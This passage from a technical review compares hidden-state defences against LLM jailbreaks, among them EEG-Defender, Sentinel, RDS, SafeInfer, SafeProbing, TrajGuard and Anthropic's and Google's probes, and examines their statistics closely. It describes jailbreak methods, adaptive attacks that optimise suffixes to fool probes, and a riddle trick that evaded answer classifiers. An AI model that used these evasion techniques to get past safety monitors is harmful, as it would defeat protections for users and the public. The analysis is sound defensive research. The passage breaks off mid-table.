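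The software counts the "harmful" votes over the first share α of the layers and compares the total with a threshold t. In a 32-layer model with α = 0.75, it counts votes from the first 24 layers. Vicuna's threshold is 12, so a prompt with 14 "harmful" votes gets a refusal.

The paper's formula requires more than t votes for a refusal, but the accompanying text has the model refuse when the count reaches t. The two rules therefore disagree when a prompt gets exactly 12 votes on Vicuna, whose threshold is 12. Under the formula, Vicuna refuses at 13 votes, the smallest possible majority, and Llama 2, whose threshold is 11, refuses at 12 votes out of 24.

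The count ignores how close each vote was. A layer where the two distances are 0.14 and 0.08 counts as much as one where they are 0.60 and 0.05. The votes are also far from independent, because each layer starts from the output of the one before and neighbouring layers usually have similar hidden states, so fourteen votes may represent only a few separate pieces of evidence.

### How jailbreaks move through the layers

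The method can work only if the early layers place jailbreaks nearer to plainly harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It also assumes that prompts the model already refuses are a good guide to attacks that it doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed because later layers move them towards the harmless prompts. In the example above, a jailbreak that was at (5, 12) in an early layer might be at (12, 5) in a late one. If the prototypes stayed the same, it would then be 0.03 from the harmless group and 0.62 from the refused group, so the late layer's vote would be "harmless".

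To look for this movement, they took 60 harmless prompts, 60 plainly harmful ones and 60 successful jailbreaks, and reduced each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to two to plot it. At layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks lay close to the harmful prompts. They had moved slightly towards the harmless ones at layer 12, and much further by layers 28 and 32. In the last layer of Vicuna, the jailbreaks lay around the boundary between the two groups, while in Llama 2 they were scattered.

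A two-dimensional plot can leave out a lot, so the layer-by-layer test is more informative. Zhao and colleagues trained a prototype classifier and a small neural network at every layer, then used them to identify harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Accuracy was above 80% up to layer 12 on both Vicuna and Llama 2, and lower in the later layers.

The test set seems to have contained only harmful prompts. If so, "accuracy" means the share of them that a classifier caught, and a classifier that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%. A separate test used the ToxicChat test set, which includes harmless prompts. EEG-Defender on Llama 2 caught 96.1% of the harmful prompts in that set, but 38.8% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Its overall score was still slightly higher than those of the seven other detectors tested, although it had an advantage because its prototypes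 also came from ToxicChat.

The choice of α also gives some support to the idea of movement. When Zhao and colleagues used the votes of all 32 of Vicuna's layers and adjusted the threshold so that the model still answered about 90% of harmless prompts, the average attack success rate was 5 points higher than with α = 0.75, as one would expect if the last layers often vote "harmless" on jailbreaks.

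Other work only partly supports this. The LED paper also reports that jailbreaks stay similar to plainly harmful prompts until the late layers, but in the early layers harmless versions were similar too. A jailbreak may therefore be near the harmful prompts in an early layer without being far from the harmless ones. *TrajGuard* reports that at the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often overlap with harmless prompts and drift towards the harmful region only as the model writes its response. This finding and EEG-Defender's could both be right if *TrajGuard* measured later layers than EEG-Defender uses.

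### Ten attacks on two models

For the main test, Zhao and colleagues chose 50 harmful questions from AdvBench and turned them into 750 jailbreaks. Five attacks produced two prompts per question. One of these attacks, TAP, is a relative of PAIR that explores many branches of rewrites. The other five used fixed templates and produced one prompt per question. The "distractor" template, for example, hides the harmful question among harmless tasks such as writing a recipe for cookies. The table shows attack success rates as measured by a keyword judge.

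| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, EEG-Defender | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, EEG-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 19% | 13% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| PAIR | 99% | 30% | 90% | 40% |
| TAP | 92% | 11% | 49% | 17% |
| AIM (role-play) | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 60% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Distractor | 100% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
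| Refusal suppression | 78% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Distractor and negated | 92% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Average | 87.3% | 8.4% | 27.1% | 5.7% |

The headline claim is that EEG-Defender cuts attack success by about 85%. This figure is the unweighted average of the relative reductions on Vicuna (90.4%) and Llama 2 (79.0%). Attack success fell by 78.9 percentage points on Vicuna and 21.4 on Llama 2.

PAIR and TAP account for all the remaining successes on Llama 2. Since EEG-Defender doesn't alter the answers it lets through, the table also indicates how many successful attacks it missed. For PAIR on Llama 2, it missed 40 out of 90, or 44%.

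The undefended PAIR figure of 90% is far above the 18% that SafeDecoding reports for the same model. Zhao and colleagues generated 75 PAIR prompts per question and preferred those that had already worked. This makes the test harder than using unselected prompts, but the attacks were still fixed.

On Guanaco, the defence cut average attack success from 67.7% to 10.0%, but the Wikipedia attack succeeded in 28% of cases with or without it. Vicuna's answer rate on harmless prompts fell moderately, from 95.67% to 89%.

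Zhao and colleagues also swapped the prototypes between models. With Vicuna's prototypes, average attack success on Llama 2 rose only from 5.7% to 8.1%, but with Llama 2's prototypes, it rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on Vicuna. The researchers suggest that different models may have similar internal representations. This version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so these two models were always likely to have similar ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether prototypes would work across unrelated models.

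### Adding successful attacks to the reference group

The defence worked less well on Vicuna when its examples of harmful prompts included successful jailbreaks, even though these are what it has to catch. Zhao and colleagues tested this by using all the harmful ToxicChat prompts, whether or not the model had refused them. Unrefused prompts then made up almost two-thirds of the reference group. Average attack success rose from 8.4% to 12.1%, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 89.00% to 84.67%.

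Zhao and colleagues think that the added prompts pulled the harmful prototype towards the harmless one, which would make the groups harder to separate. But the results for individual attacks are less clear than the average:

| Attack on Vicuna | Refused prompts only | All harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19% | 6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 8% | 43% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 61% |
| PAIR | 30% | 1% |
| TAP | 11% | 2% |
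| Wikipedia | 16% | 6% |

With the larger reference group, the defence did much worse against AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer but better against the other four attacks in the table, including PAIR, which the original version handled worst. The four attacks not in the table succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases with either group. The change therefore moved the prototype closer to some kinds of attack and further from others, rather than simply blurring the boundary. This suggests that a single average can't represent all harmful prompts well.

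Using both versions and refusing a prompt whenever either one flagged it would have kept average attack success at or below 2.3% on these prompts. The model would have answered between about 78% and 85% of the harmless prompts, depending on how many of them both versions wrongly flagged.

### Intent, topic or style?

A layer could separate the two groups of prompts without representing what the user intends. It might respond to alarming words, unusual formatting or differences between the datasets the examples came from.

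Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that the layers respond to more than an attack's formatting. They took successful jailbreaks and replaced the harmful question with a harmless one, leaving the rest of the attack almost unchanged. On Vicuna, a GCG prompt for a social media bot to spread disinformation got 20 "harmful" votes, but got 7 when "inspiration and news" replaced disinformation and fake news. On Llama 2, a question about fake grassroots campaigns inside a distractor prompt got 19 votes, and a nonsensical question about hosting a party in its place got 10, just below the threshold.

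However, the replacement changed the topic as well as the intent. A better test would keep the topic, for example by asking how journalists can identify bots that spread disinformation. If the layers also classified that prompt as harmful, they would be responding to the topic rather than the user's intent.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained two linear probes (simple classifiers of hidden states) on Vicuna 7B, one on an early layer and one on a middle layer. The early probe separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests that it mainly detected where a text came from.

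They then ran both probes on 800 jailbreaks from an attack similar to AutoDAN. The early probe blocked none, and the middle one blocked 30. The 800 included 100 prompts that the attack had produced against the undefended model, so the early probe failed even when the attacker hadn't tried to evade it. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the early probe raised the refusal rate by 7 points and the middle one by 18.

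These probes differ from EEG-Defender, which combines 24 layers and, as the Vicuna results show, raises a fair number of false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set theirs to block only 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. But their results show that a classifier can separate ordinary harmful and harmless prompts quite well and still miss nearly every jailbreak. The middle probe had an AUROC of 0.93, which means it had a 93% chance of scoring a random harmful example above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

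In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a reproduction of EEG-Defender and got much worse results than the original. It flagged 18% of text jailbreaks and 77% of harmless texts. They had chosen its threshold to keep false alarms below 0.1% on a different set of prompts.

SALLIE is a rival detector, and a reproduction may differ from the original in important ways. The harmless texts were counterparts to prompt injections (text that tries to override an application's instructions), so they may have differed considerably from the chat messages in ToxicChat. Another hidden-state method, PIShield, flagged every harmless text in the same test. Thresholds for such detectors probably transfer badly to new kinds of text, as one would expect if the votes depend heavily on topic and style.

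### An input filter that borrows the model's layers

EEG-Defender counts as a defence inside the model because it needs the model's hidden states, but like an input filter, it decides once per answer, from the prompt alone. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) classes guards that read internal states as prefilters and rates them the most reliable of the defences it compared.

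Using the model's own layers means the operator doesn't need to run a second model, since the first has to process the prompt anyway. The reference group also reflects what this particular model already refuses. But nobody has shown that the layers must belong to the model that answers. One could test this by letting Llama 2's layers judge the prompts while Vicuna writes the answers. If attack success stayed as low as before, the method would be an ordinary filter, and using the model's own layers would only be a convenience. Azov and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for closed models, with an open model in front as the guard, but they did not test it.

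Like any input filter, EEG-Defender can't react to what the model writes. If a prompt gets only 11 votes, the model finishes its answer even if it is plainly harmful. Detectors that check the answer during generation have more chances to stop it.

Zhao and colleagues also haven't tested multi-turn conversations. An attacker might start with a harmless story and ask for one more detail in each message, so that no single message looks like a harmful request. The software could check the hidden state at the end of each new message, which would also reflect the earlier ones. But the prototypes come from single prompts, so the hidden state of a long conversation might be far from both.

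### Sentinel: choosing layers that miss different attacks

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security, 2026), Liu, He and colleagues also use several layers to judge the prompt before the model answers. Their guard, Sentinel, selects a few layers with different weaknesses and feeds their hidden states into one trained classifier instead of counting votes.

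Liu and colleagues train a small neural network, or probe, on each layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They discard layers whose probes have too low an AUROC and rank the rest. They then disguise harmful prompts, for instance by adding that the content is fictional or by asking the model to imagine being a detective. The responses of a layer's probe to these disguises form a list of numbers called the layer's behaviour vector.

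The selection starts with the highest-ranked layer and works down the list. It adds a layer only if its behaviour vector has a low enough cosine similarity to those of all the layers already chosen. Suppose that there are two disguises, the similarity limit is 0.9, and three layers have these behaviour vectors:

| Layer, in order of rank | Behaviour vector | Similarity to layers already chosen | Decision |
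|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | – | keep |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 to A | keep |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 to A, 0.96 to B | drop |

Layer C adds little because it responds to the disguises in almost the same way as B. Finally, the software joins the hidden states of the chosen layers into one long vector and trains the classifier on it. (The paper describes this classifier as a logistic regression in one place and as a small neural network in another.)

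The procedure selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B and eight layers for Qwen3-8B, the last of which was layer 32 of 36. A guard that uses layer 32 can still stop the answer before its first word, but it saves almost none of the computation needed to process the prompt.

The layer-by-layer measurements support part of Zhao and colleagues' account of how a jailbreak prompt's hidden state changes as it passes through the model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, disguises that changed a prompt's meaning shifted its hidden state in the early layers. Its similarity to the original prompt's hidden state then stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and fell sharply after layer 25. Across the tests, such disguises reduced the model's own refusals by 41% but the performance of the middle-layer probes by only 6%.

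### What Sentinel learned to detect

Sentinel's training data leave open whether its probes detect harm or only differences in topic and style. The harmful class consists of 1,000 text descriptions that a program generated from sexually explicit images. For the harmless class, Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 1,000 sentences about pleasant scenes at home. A classifier could separate the two sets just by recognising sexual content, even though Liu and colleagues describe them as structurally matched. In Qwen3-4B, the probes already worked well after the first layer, where the hidden states probably still depend mostly on individual words.

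Three of the four main benchmarks (SneakyPrompt, I2P and MMA) also consist largely of unsafe prompts for image generators, so they resemble the training data. The fourth, Labelled, mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. The table compares Sentinel's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 and a classifier for sexual content.

| Benchmark | Sentinel on Llama 3.1 8B | NSFW Text Classifier | Llama Guard 3 8B |
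|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 96.3% | 89.2% | 82.6% |
| I2P | 96.5% | 62.6% | 51.8% |
| MMA | 97.6% | 94.2% | 61.0% |
| Labelled | 84.3% | 83.7% | 37.9% |

Sentinel's result on the Labelled benchmark is much weaker than it looks, because a program that flagged every text would have scored about the same. Sentinel caught 99.1% of the harmful texts, and 84.9% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 84% of all the texts were harmful and that Sentinel flagged roughly 95% of the harmless ones. On the other three benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report no false alarms.

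Sentinel flagged 91.2% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, compared with 71.8% for JBShield. This is better evidence that it can detect more than sexual content, but the paper's description suggests the set contains only jailbreaks, so the result probably doesn't measure false alarms. Sentinel also distinguished multi-turn jailbreaks from ordinary conversations with 97.0% accuracy, without extra training. The two kinds came from different datasets, so differences in style may have helped here too.

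### Sentinel's own adaptive tests

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defence. They assumed an attacker who knows the chosen layers, the probes and the thresholds. A search based on GCG took up to 500 steps to find a suffix that would make the guard classify a harmful prompt as harmless.

The attack succeeded every time against a guard that used only one layer, taking 13.1 steps on average. Its success rate against the full Sentinel rose from 17% to at most 58% before levelling off. Liu and colleagues found that suffixes which lowered the harm score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones, so the search couldn't lower the score in every layer at once.

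Combining layers made this attack harder, but 58% is still a high success rate, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim of more than 94% accuracy under adaptive attack. The search may also have been harder than necessary, because it seems to have been designed to lower the scores of all the individual probes together. An attacker would only need to lower the single score that the deployed guard gives.

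In another test, the attacker also had to keep the hidden states close to those of a prompt that the model refuses, and this attack consistently failed. Liu and colleagues conclude that Sentinel makes such optimisation practically infeasible. But the guard doesn't check for that closeness, so a real attacker would have no reason to accept the restriction. Their formula for the attack also rewards only evading the guard, not obtaining a harmful answer, so the 58% may include prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

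## Checking and correcting the answer while it is being written

EEG-Defender and Sentinel classify the prompt before the model generates its first token, and SafeDecoding stops intervening after the second. Some harm only becomes visible later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak that scatters the words of a harmful question over several functions in a piece of code. The question becomes readable only when the model reassembles it in its answer.

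*TrajGuard* measured how many tokens a model generates before its hidden states reveal such an attack. On average, Vicuna 7B's hidden states entered the high-risk region almost as soon as the answer began, while Llama 2 7B's took more than 37 tokens.

A defence that checks an answer as the model writes it can replace the next token with a safer candidate, change the whole next-token distribution, or stop and return a refusal. The first two methods can turn a harmful answer into a cautious one, but they may also distort harmless answers. Stopping does not change answers that pass the check, but after a false alarm the user gets a refusal instead of a harmless answer.

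### Replacing the next token

*Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, ACL 2025) presents a method called RDS. At every step, RDS takes the model's k most probable next tokens and computes the hidden state that would follow each one. A small classifier scores these hidden states, and RDS chooses the next token by score alone. Because a hidden state reflects all the preceding text, the same token can score differently in different answers.

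The classifier learned from the last-layer hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Its score is

score = W·Vᵀ·(h − u) + b

where h is the hidden state, u is the average over the training prompts, V keeps only the main directions in which those prompts differ, and W and b are learned numbers. Training pushes the score up for harmful prompts and down for harmless ones.

The paper describes RDS as choosing the least harmful candidate, but its formula picks the candidate with the highest "harmful score". An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why this works. In answers to harmful prompts, tokens from refusals scored higher than tokens from compliant answers. The classifier may therefore be responding to something like the refusal direction described earlier, in which case the highest-scoring token is the one most typical of a refusal.

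Suppose an answer has reached "The best way of stealing a car is" and the candidates are "to" (probability 0.60, score 1.2), "by" (0.25, score 0.9) and "not" (0.05, score 2.1). RDS picks "not", which has the highest score but the lowest probability. In a real example from the paper, RDS continued the same opening by calling the theft "not advisable".

Running the full model once for every candidate would be slow, so RDS adapts an idea from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. RDS uses a small add-on, the speculative head, to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the candidate token. The head has only one full model layer and one simpler layer.

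For each model, the table shows the share of plain harmful requests it answered (averaged over three benchmarks), the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused, and its speed in tokens per second.

| Model | Harmful answered, no defence | Harmful answered, RDS | XSTest refused, no defence | XSTest refused, RDS | Speed, no defence | Speed, RDS | Speed, RDS without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
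| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 5.3% | 4% | 0% | 41.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.0% | 1.3% | 20% | 12% | 31.7 | 78.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 34.6 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.0% | 0% | 64% | 64% | 42.3 | 97.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 38.8 | 70.0 | 22.3 |

RDS made models twice as fast when it used a speculative head, but the comparison is uneven because the undefended models had no such head. Without it, RDS ran at 50% to 59% of their speed. The paper's formulas also suggest that, once the full model has processed the prompt, the head writes the whole answer without the full model checking it. If so, much of the speed comes from using a smaller model. This could explain why answer quality fell slightly on the five-point Just-Eval scale, from 4.49 to 4.38 for Vicuna 13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 for Llama 2.

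Zeng and colleagues present RDS as a jailbreak defence but tested it on plain harmful requests, not jailbreak prompts, which is the larger gap in the evidence. They also report no adaptive attack. They acknowledge that RDS may be unable to refuse if no refusal token is among the top k candidates. SafeDecoding's shortlist has the same weakness, but RDS has another chance to refuse at every token.

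### Subtracting a harmful model

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, AAAI 2025) changes the next-token distribution at every step. It applies the same two stages to harmless and harmful prompts, whether or not there is a warning sign.

SafeInfer's first stage is a form of steering. Banerjee and colleagues wrote roughly 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. They ran these prompts through the model, averaged the output of each of its most influential attention heads (the units that make up each layer's attention part), and summed the averages into a vector. SafeInfer adds half of this vector to the hidden state at layer 9.

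The second stage turns SafeDecoding's idea around. Instead of training an expert to refuse, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, so that it complies. For each token, SafeInfer takes the larger of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives a combined distribution C, which it subtracts from the steered model's distribution p:

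score(x) = p(x) − 0.99·C(x)

Suppose the steered model gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "The" probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the harmful copy gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The larger probabilities for each word are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, which rescale to about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The scores are −0.14 for "Sure", 0.11 for "Sorry" and 0.03 for "The", so the answer begins with "Sorry".

When the two models agree completely, C equals p, so every score is 1% of the original probability and the ranking stays the same. This helps explain how the method can run throughout a harmless answer without ruining it.

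However, the subtraction has little effect on a model that is nearly certain to comply. If the steered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98 and "Sorry" 0.02, and the harmful copy gives them 0.999 and 0.001, "Sure" still scores higher, at 0.009 against 0.001. The steering would have to reduce the model's certainty first.

Steering seems to contribute fairly little in the tests. On plain AdvBench requests, Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 20.0% of cases without a defence, 14.6% with steering alone, 1.9% with subtraction alone and 2.7% with both. On TechHazardQA, a set of technology-related requests, the figures were 43.0%, 45.6%, 8.9% and 6.1%, in the same order.

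Banerjee and colleagues tested SafeInfer against five jailbreaks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception and GPTFuzzer), but only on Llama 2. On AdvBench, it cut the jailbreaks' success rates from 29–52% to 0–7%. On their own benchmark, HarmEval, the success rates with SafeInfer were 2% or less. But they took SafeInfer's safe examples and harmful training data from HarmEval, so the method may have had an unfair advantage there.

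The other three models, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon, were tested only on requests without these attacks. Even with SafeInfer on, Mistral answered between 22% and 48% of those requests, depending on the benchmark.

Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17.8% to 20.1% for Llama 2 and stayed at 5.2% for Mistral. The paper defines this rate as the share of responses that fully comply, but "comply" must be a mistake for "refuse". The paper gives no figure for delay, but running a second model of the same size for every token should roughly double the computation. It also reports no adaptive attack.

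### Testing whether a disclaimer would fit

Models sometimes write harmful instructions and then add that what they have described is illegal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, published in January 2026, introduces SafeProbing, which uses this tendency to detect harmful answers. At a random 20% of steps, the software appends "Note that this is" to the answer so far, without showing it to the user, and measures how likely a model is to continue with "illegal and unethical".

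The measure is the average loss over the tokens of the phrase:

loss = −(1/n)·Σ log P(token i | answer so far, "Note that this is", earlier tokens of the phrase)

A low loss means the phrase would be a natural continuation. If the loss falls below 2.0 at any check, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. That threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% per token. The table gives three examples with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token.

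| Answer so far | "illegal" | "and" | "unethical" | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for emptying someone else's bank account | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | stop |
| A recipe for lentil soup | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 5.01 | continue |
| The plot of a heist film | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.63 | stop |

The heist film could trigger a false alarm because each word's probability is calculated given the words before it, and after "illegal and", the word "unethical" is fairly likely whatever the answer is about. The average can therefore fall below the threshold even if the model gives "illegal" itself only a 1% chance. More generally, a disclaimer can fit a harmless description of a crime as well as it fits instructions for committing one.

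False alarms were uncommon. SafeProbing refused 18 of XSTest's harmless prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B and 11 on Mistral 7B. But detection depends heavily on the choice of phrase. During AutoDAN attacks on Qwen, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 2.28 for "against the law", so a threshold of 2.0 would often miss attacks if "against the law" were used.

The original model writes the answer, and a fine-tuned copy checks it. Training on about 900 labelled responses taught the copy to assign the disclaimer a higher probability after harmful text and a lower one after harmless text. This training isn't essential, because the original model can also act as the checker. On Qwen, the share of safe responses averaged 93.1% over three attacks with the fine-tuned copy as the checker and 90.3% with the original model. The training made more difference on Mistral, where the averages were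 97.8% with the fine-tuned copy and 87.4% with the original model.

The best evidence for checking during the answer comes from varying when the checks happen. In one example, Qwen wrote a guide to identity theft. The loss was 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 during the instructions, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about prevention, so a single check at the end would have let the whole guide through.

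The same pattern appeared with ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a harmful request and nests it in a task such as completing a table. Without a defence, 20.4% of Qwen's responses to these prompts were safe. One check at the end raised the share to 33.1%, checks at 5% of steps raised it to 81.5%, and checks at 20% of steps raised it to 87.9%.

The main test ran seven attacks on all 520 AdvBench requests. The average attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. In a smaller test on three other models, the defence was less effective against DRA, which disguises a request and makes the model reconstruct it. DRA still succeeded in 25% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, 31% on Qwen3 8B and 39% on GLM-4 9B.

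Checking 20% of steps made answers take 48% longer on average, while checking 5% added only 12%, so 5% looks like the better choice on these figures. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and the paper reports none that tried to keep the disclaimer improbable.

### Following the hidden states

TrajGuard also stops harmful answers, but it monitors every token and consults a judge only when the hidden states look suspicious. TrajGuard first ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model and recorded the hidden states at eight selected layers. For each layer, it summarised each group by its average and its spread in each direction.

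As the model writes, the software measures how far the current hidden state lies from each group. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given gap as larger if the group varies little in that direction. The risk at a layer is

r = distance to the harmless group − distance to the harmful group

so it rises as the answer moves away from the harmless group and towards the harmful one. The software smooths r over the last eight tokens and averages it over the eight layers. It then updates a running score:

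new score = 0.8·(old score) + 0.2·(current risk)

If the score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the smoothed risk jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The score rises through 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67, 0.74 and 0.79, so the software pauses at the seventh token. If the risk had fallen back to 0 after one token, the score would never have passed 0.20.

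During the pause, a language model, by default the same one writing the answer, reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and replies with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". If it replies "unsafe", generation stops. Otherwise, the score resets to zero and generation continues.

Without the judge, TrajGuard's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts was 18.4 percentage points higher than the undefended model's, compared with 1.0 point higher for the full method. TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per prompt on everyday instructions from Alpaca, but 0.47 times on XSTest.

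*TrajGuard* reports an average detection rate of 95% over 12 attacks, including GCG, PAIR, DeepInception and several that use ciphers or other languages. This figure seems to be 100% minus the attack success rate, so it also counts attacks that would have failed anyway. The average success rates on the four main models were:

| Model | No defence | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 2% |
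| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 5% |

By the same calculation, the undefended models had a "detection rate" of 35%. TrajGuard cut the number of successful attacks by about 92%, which is still a very good result. On Qwen3 32B, the average success rate was 5%. (The text gives 0.05%, but the table shows that 0.05 is a fraction.)

The reported delay is 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna. In another test in the paper, the delay was 190 milliseconds per answer of up to 128 tokens, which would be only 1.5 milliseconds per token if the answers were full length. The difference may come from how often the prompts in each test triggered the judge.

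Plain Vicuna refused 37% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and adding TrajGuard raised that by 1.5 percentage points. The claimed false-positive rate of below 1.5% therefore refers only to the increase.

Most attacks triggered the alarm after 18 to 33 tokens on average, but DeepInception took 86. If the operator shows text as the model writes it, the user will already have read what came before the alarm. In one of the paper's examples, the answer introduces a tutorial on manipulating people before breaking off with a refusal. The operator could hold back the text until it has passed the check, but the user would wait longer for the first words.

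The evaluation also limited answers to 128 tokens, uncomfortably close to the average of 86, so it couldn't test attacks that delay the harmful part for several paragraphs.

The paper acknowledges that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could, in theory, optimise a prompt to keep the hidden states in the harmless region, but it reports no test of this attack.

### Anthropic's classifiers

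Companies have begun to use hidden-state monitors in their products. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer as it appeared. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers could evade separate prompt and answer classifiers by making the answer meaningless without the prompt. For example, a riddle might give chemicals poetic names, which the model then used in its reply. The answer classifier was not given the riddle, so the reply appeared harmless. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", a single model that repeatedly checks the unfinished answer together with the prompt.

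Testers tried to find a single jailbreak for each system that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but with only two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier, the difference could easily be due to chance.

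The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to screen the traffic. Their final system uses a linear probe, which computes

P(harmful) = σ(W·h + b)

from the hidden state h at each token, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a separate language model, whose score the system combines with the probe's.

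Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin with harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens and give more weight in training to the tokens that reveal the harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and later text as harmful. Averaging also prevents the probe from flagging the whole text because of one odd token.

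The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a "shadow deployment" on real traffic, where a system normally runs alongside the live one without affecting users. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower. The system needed less than a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier used. If the 23% extra computation reported for the old system also applies to the version in this comparison, the new checks would add about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

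People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a jailbreak that produced highly detailed answers to all eight questions. These attacks were adaptive in that the testers worked on the defended system itself and could learn from its refusals. An intermediate version without probes had also withstood the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

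### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. These probes read only the prompt, so they resemble Sentinel more than TrajGuard. Kramár and colleagues call probing the model's outputs an important direction for future work.

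The main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, which can hide a short harmful passage. If 990 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score −1 and ten consecutive tokens score 5, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless. They selected a probe that instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example is 5.

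The probe can also be combined with a language model. The probe decides the cases where its score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the rest. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a classifier on its own, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Error here is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms. False alarms count most because defenders of computer systems often ask questions very similar to an attacker's.

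Kramár and colleagues also tested the probes against ready-made jailbreaks and automated attacks. They report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### The difference that scale makes

TrajGuard and both companies' systems work in much the same way. They check the hidden states, which takes little compute, and use the result to determine when a language model should make a judgement. None of them changes the wording of permitted answers. That makes sense for a company with many customers, since a method like RDS or SafeInfer affects the choice of every token in every harmless conversation.

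However, the companies' task was narrower. The academic methods are meant to catch anything from fraud to hate speech, while Anthropic's tests concerned weapons of mass destruction and Google's concerned cyberattacks. A very low flag rate is easier to achieve with a specialised classifier, because most ordinary traffic is unrelated to its subject.

The academic tests are also far too small to show whether their methods could match that rate. TrajGuard raised no false alarms on 200 everyday instructions, but a method that wrongly stopped 1% of such instructions would still have a 13% chance of raising none. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

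## Attack success, helpfulness and speed compared

The papers on SafeDecoding (Xu et al.), LED (Wei Zhao et al.) and EEG-Defender (Chongwen Zhao et al.) all report large falls in attack success, but their figures can't be combined into one ranking because the three teams got very different attack success rates from one another on the same model. All three tested Llama 2 7B, and their results differed both with and without SafeDecoding.

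| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Defence | SafeDecoding tests | LED tests | EEG-Defender tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 18% | 2.1% | 90% |
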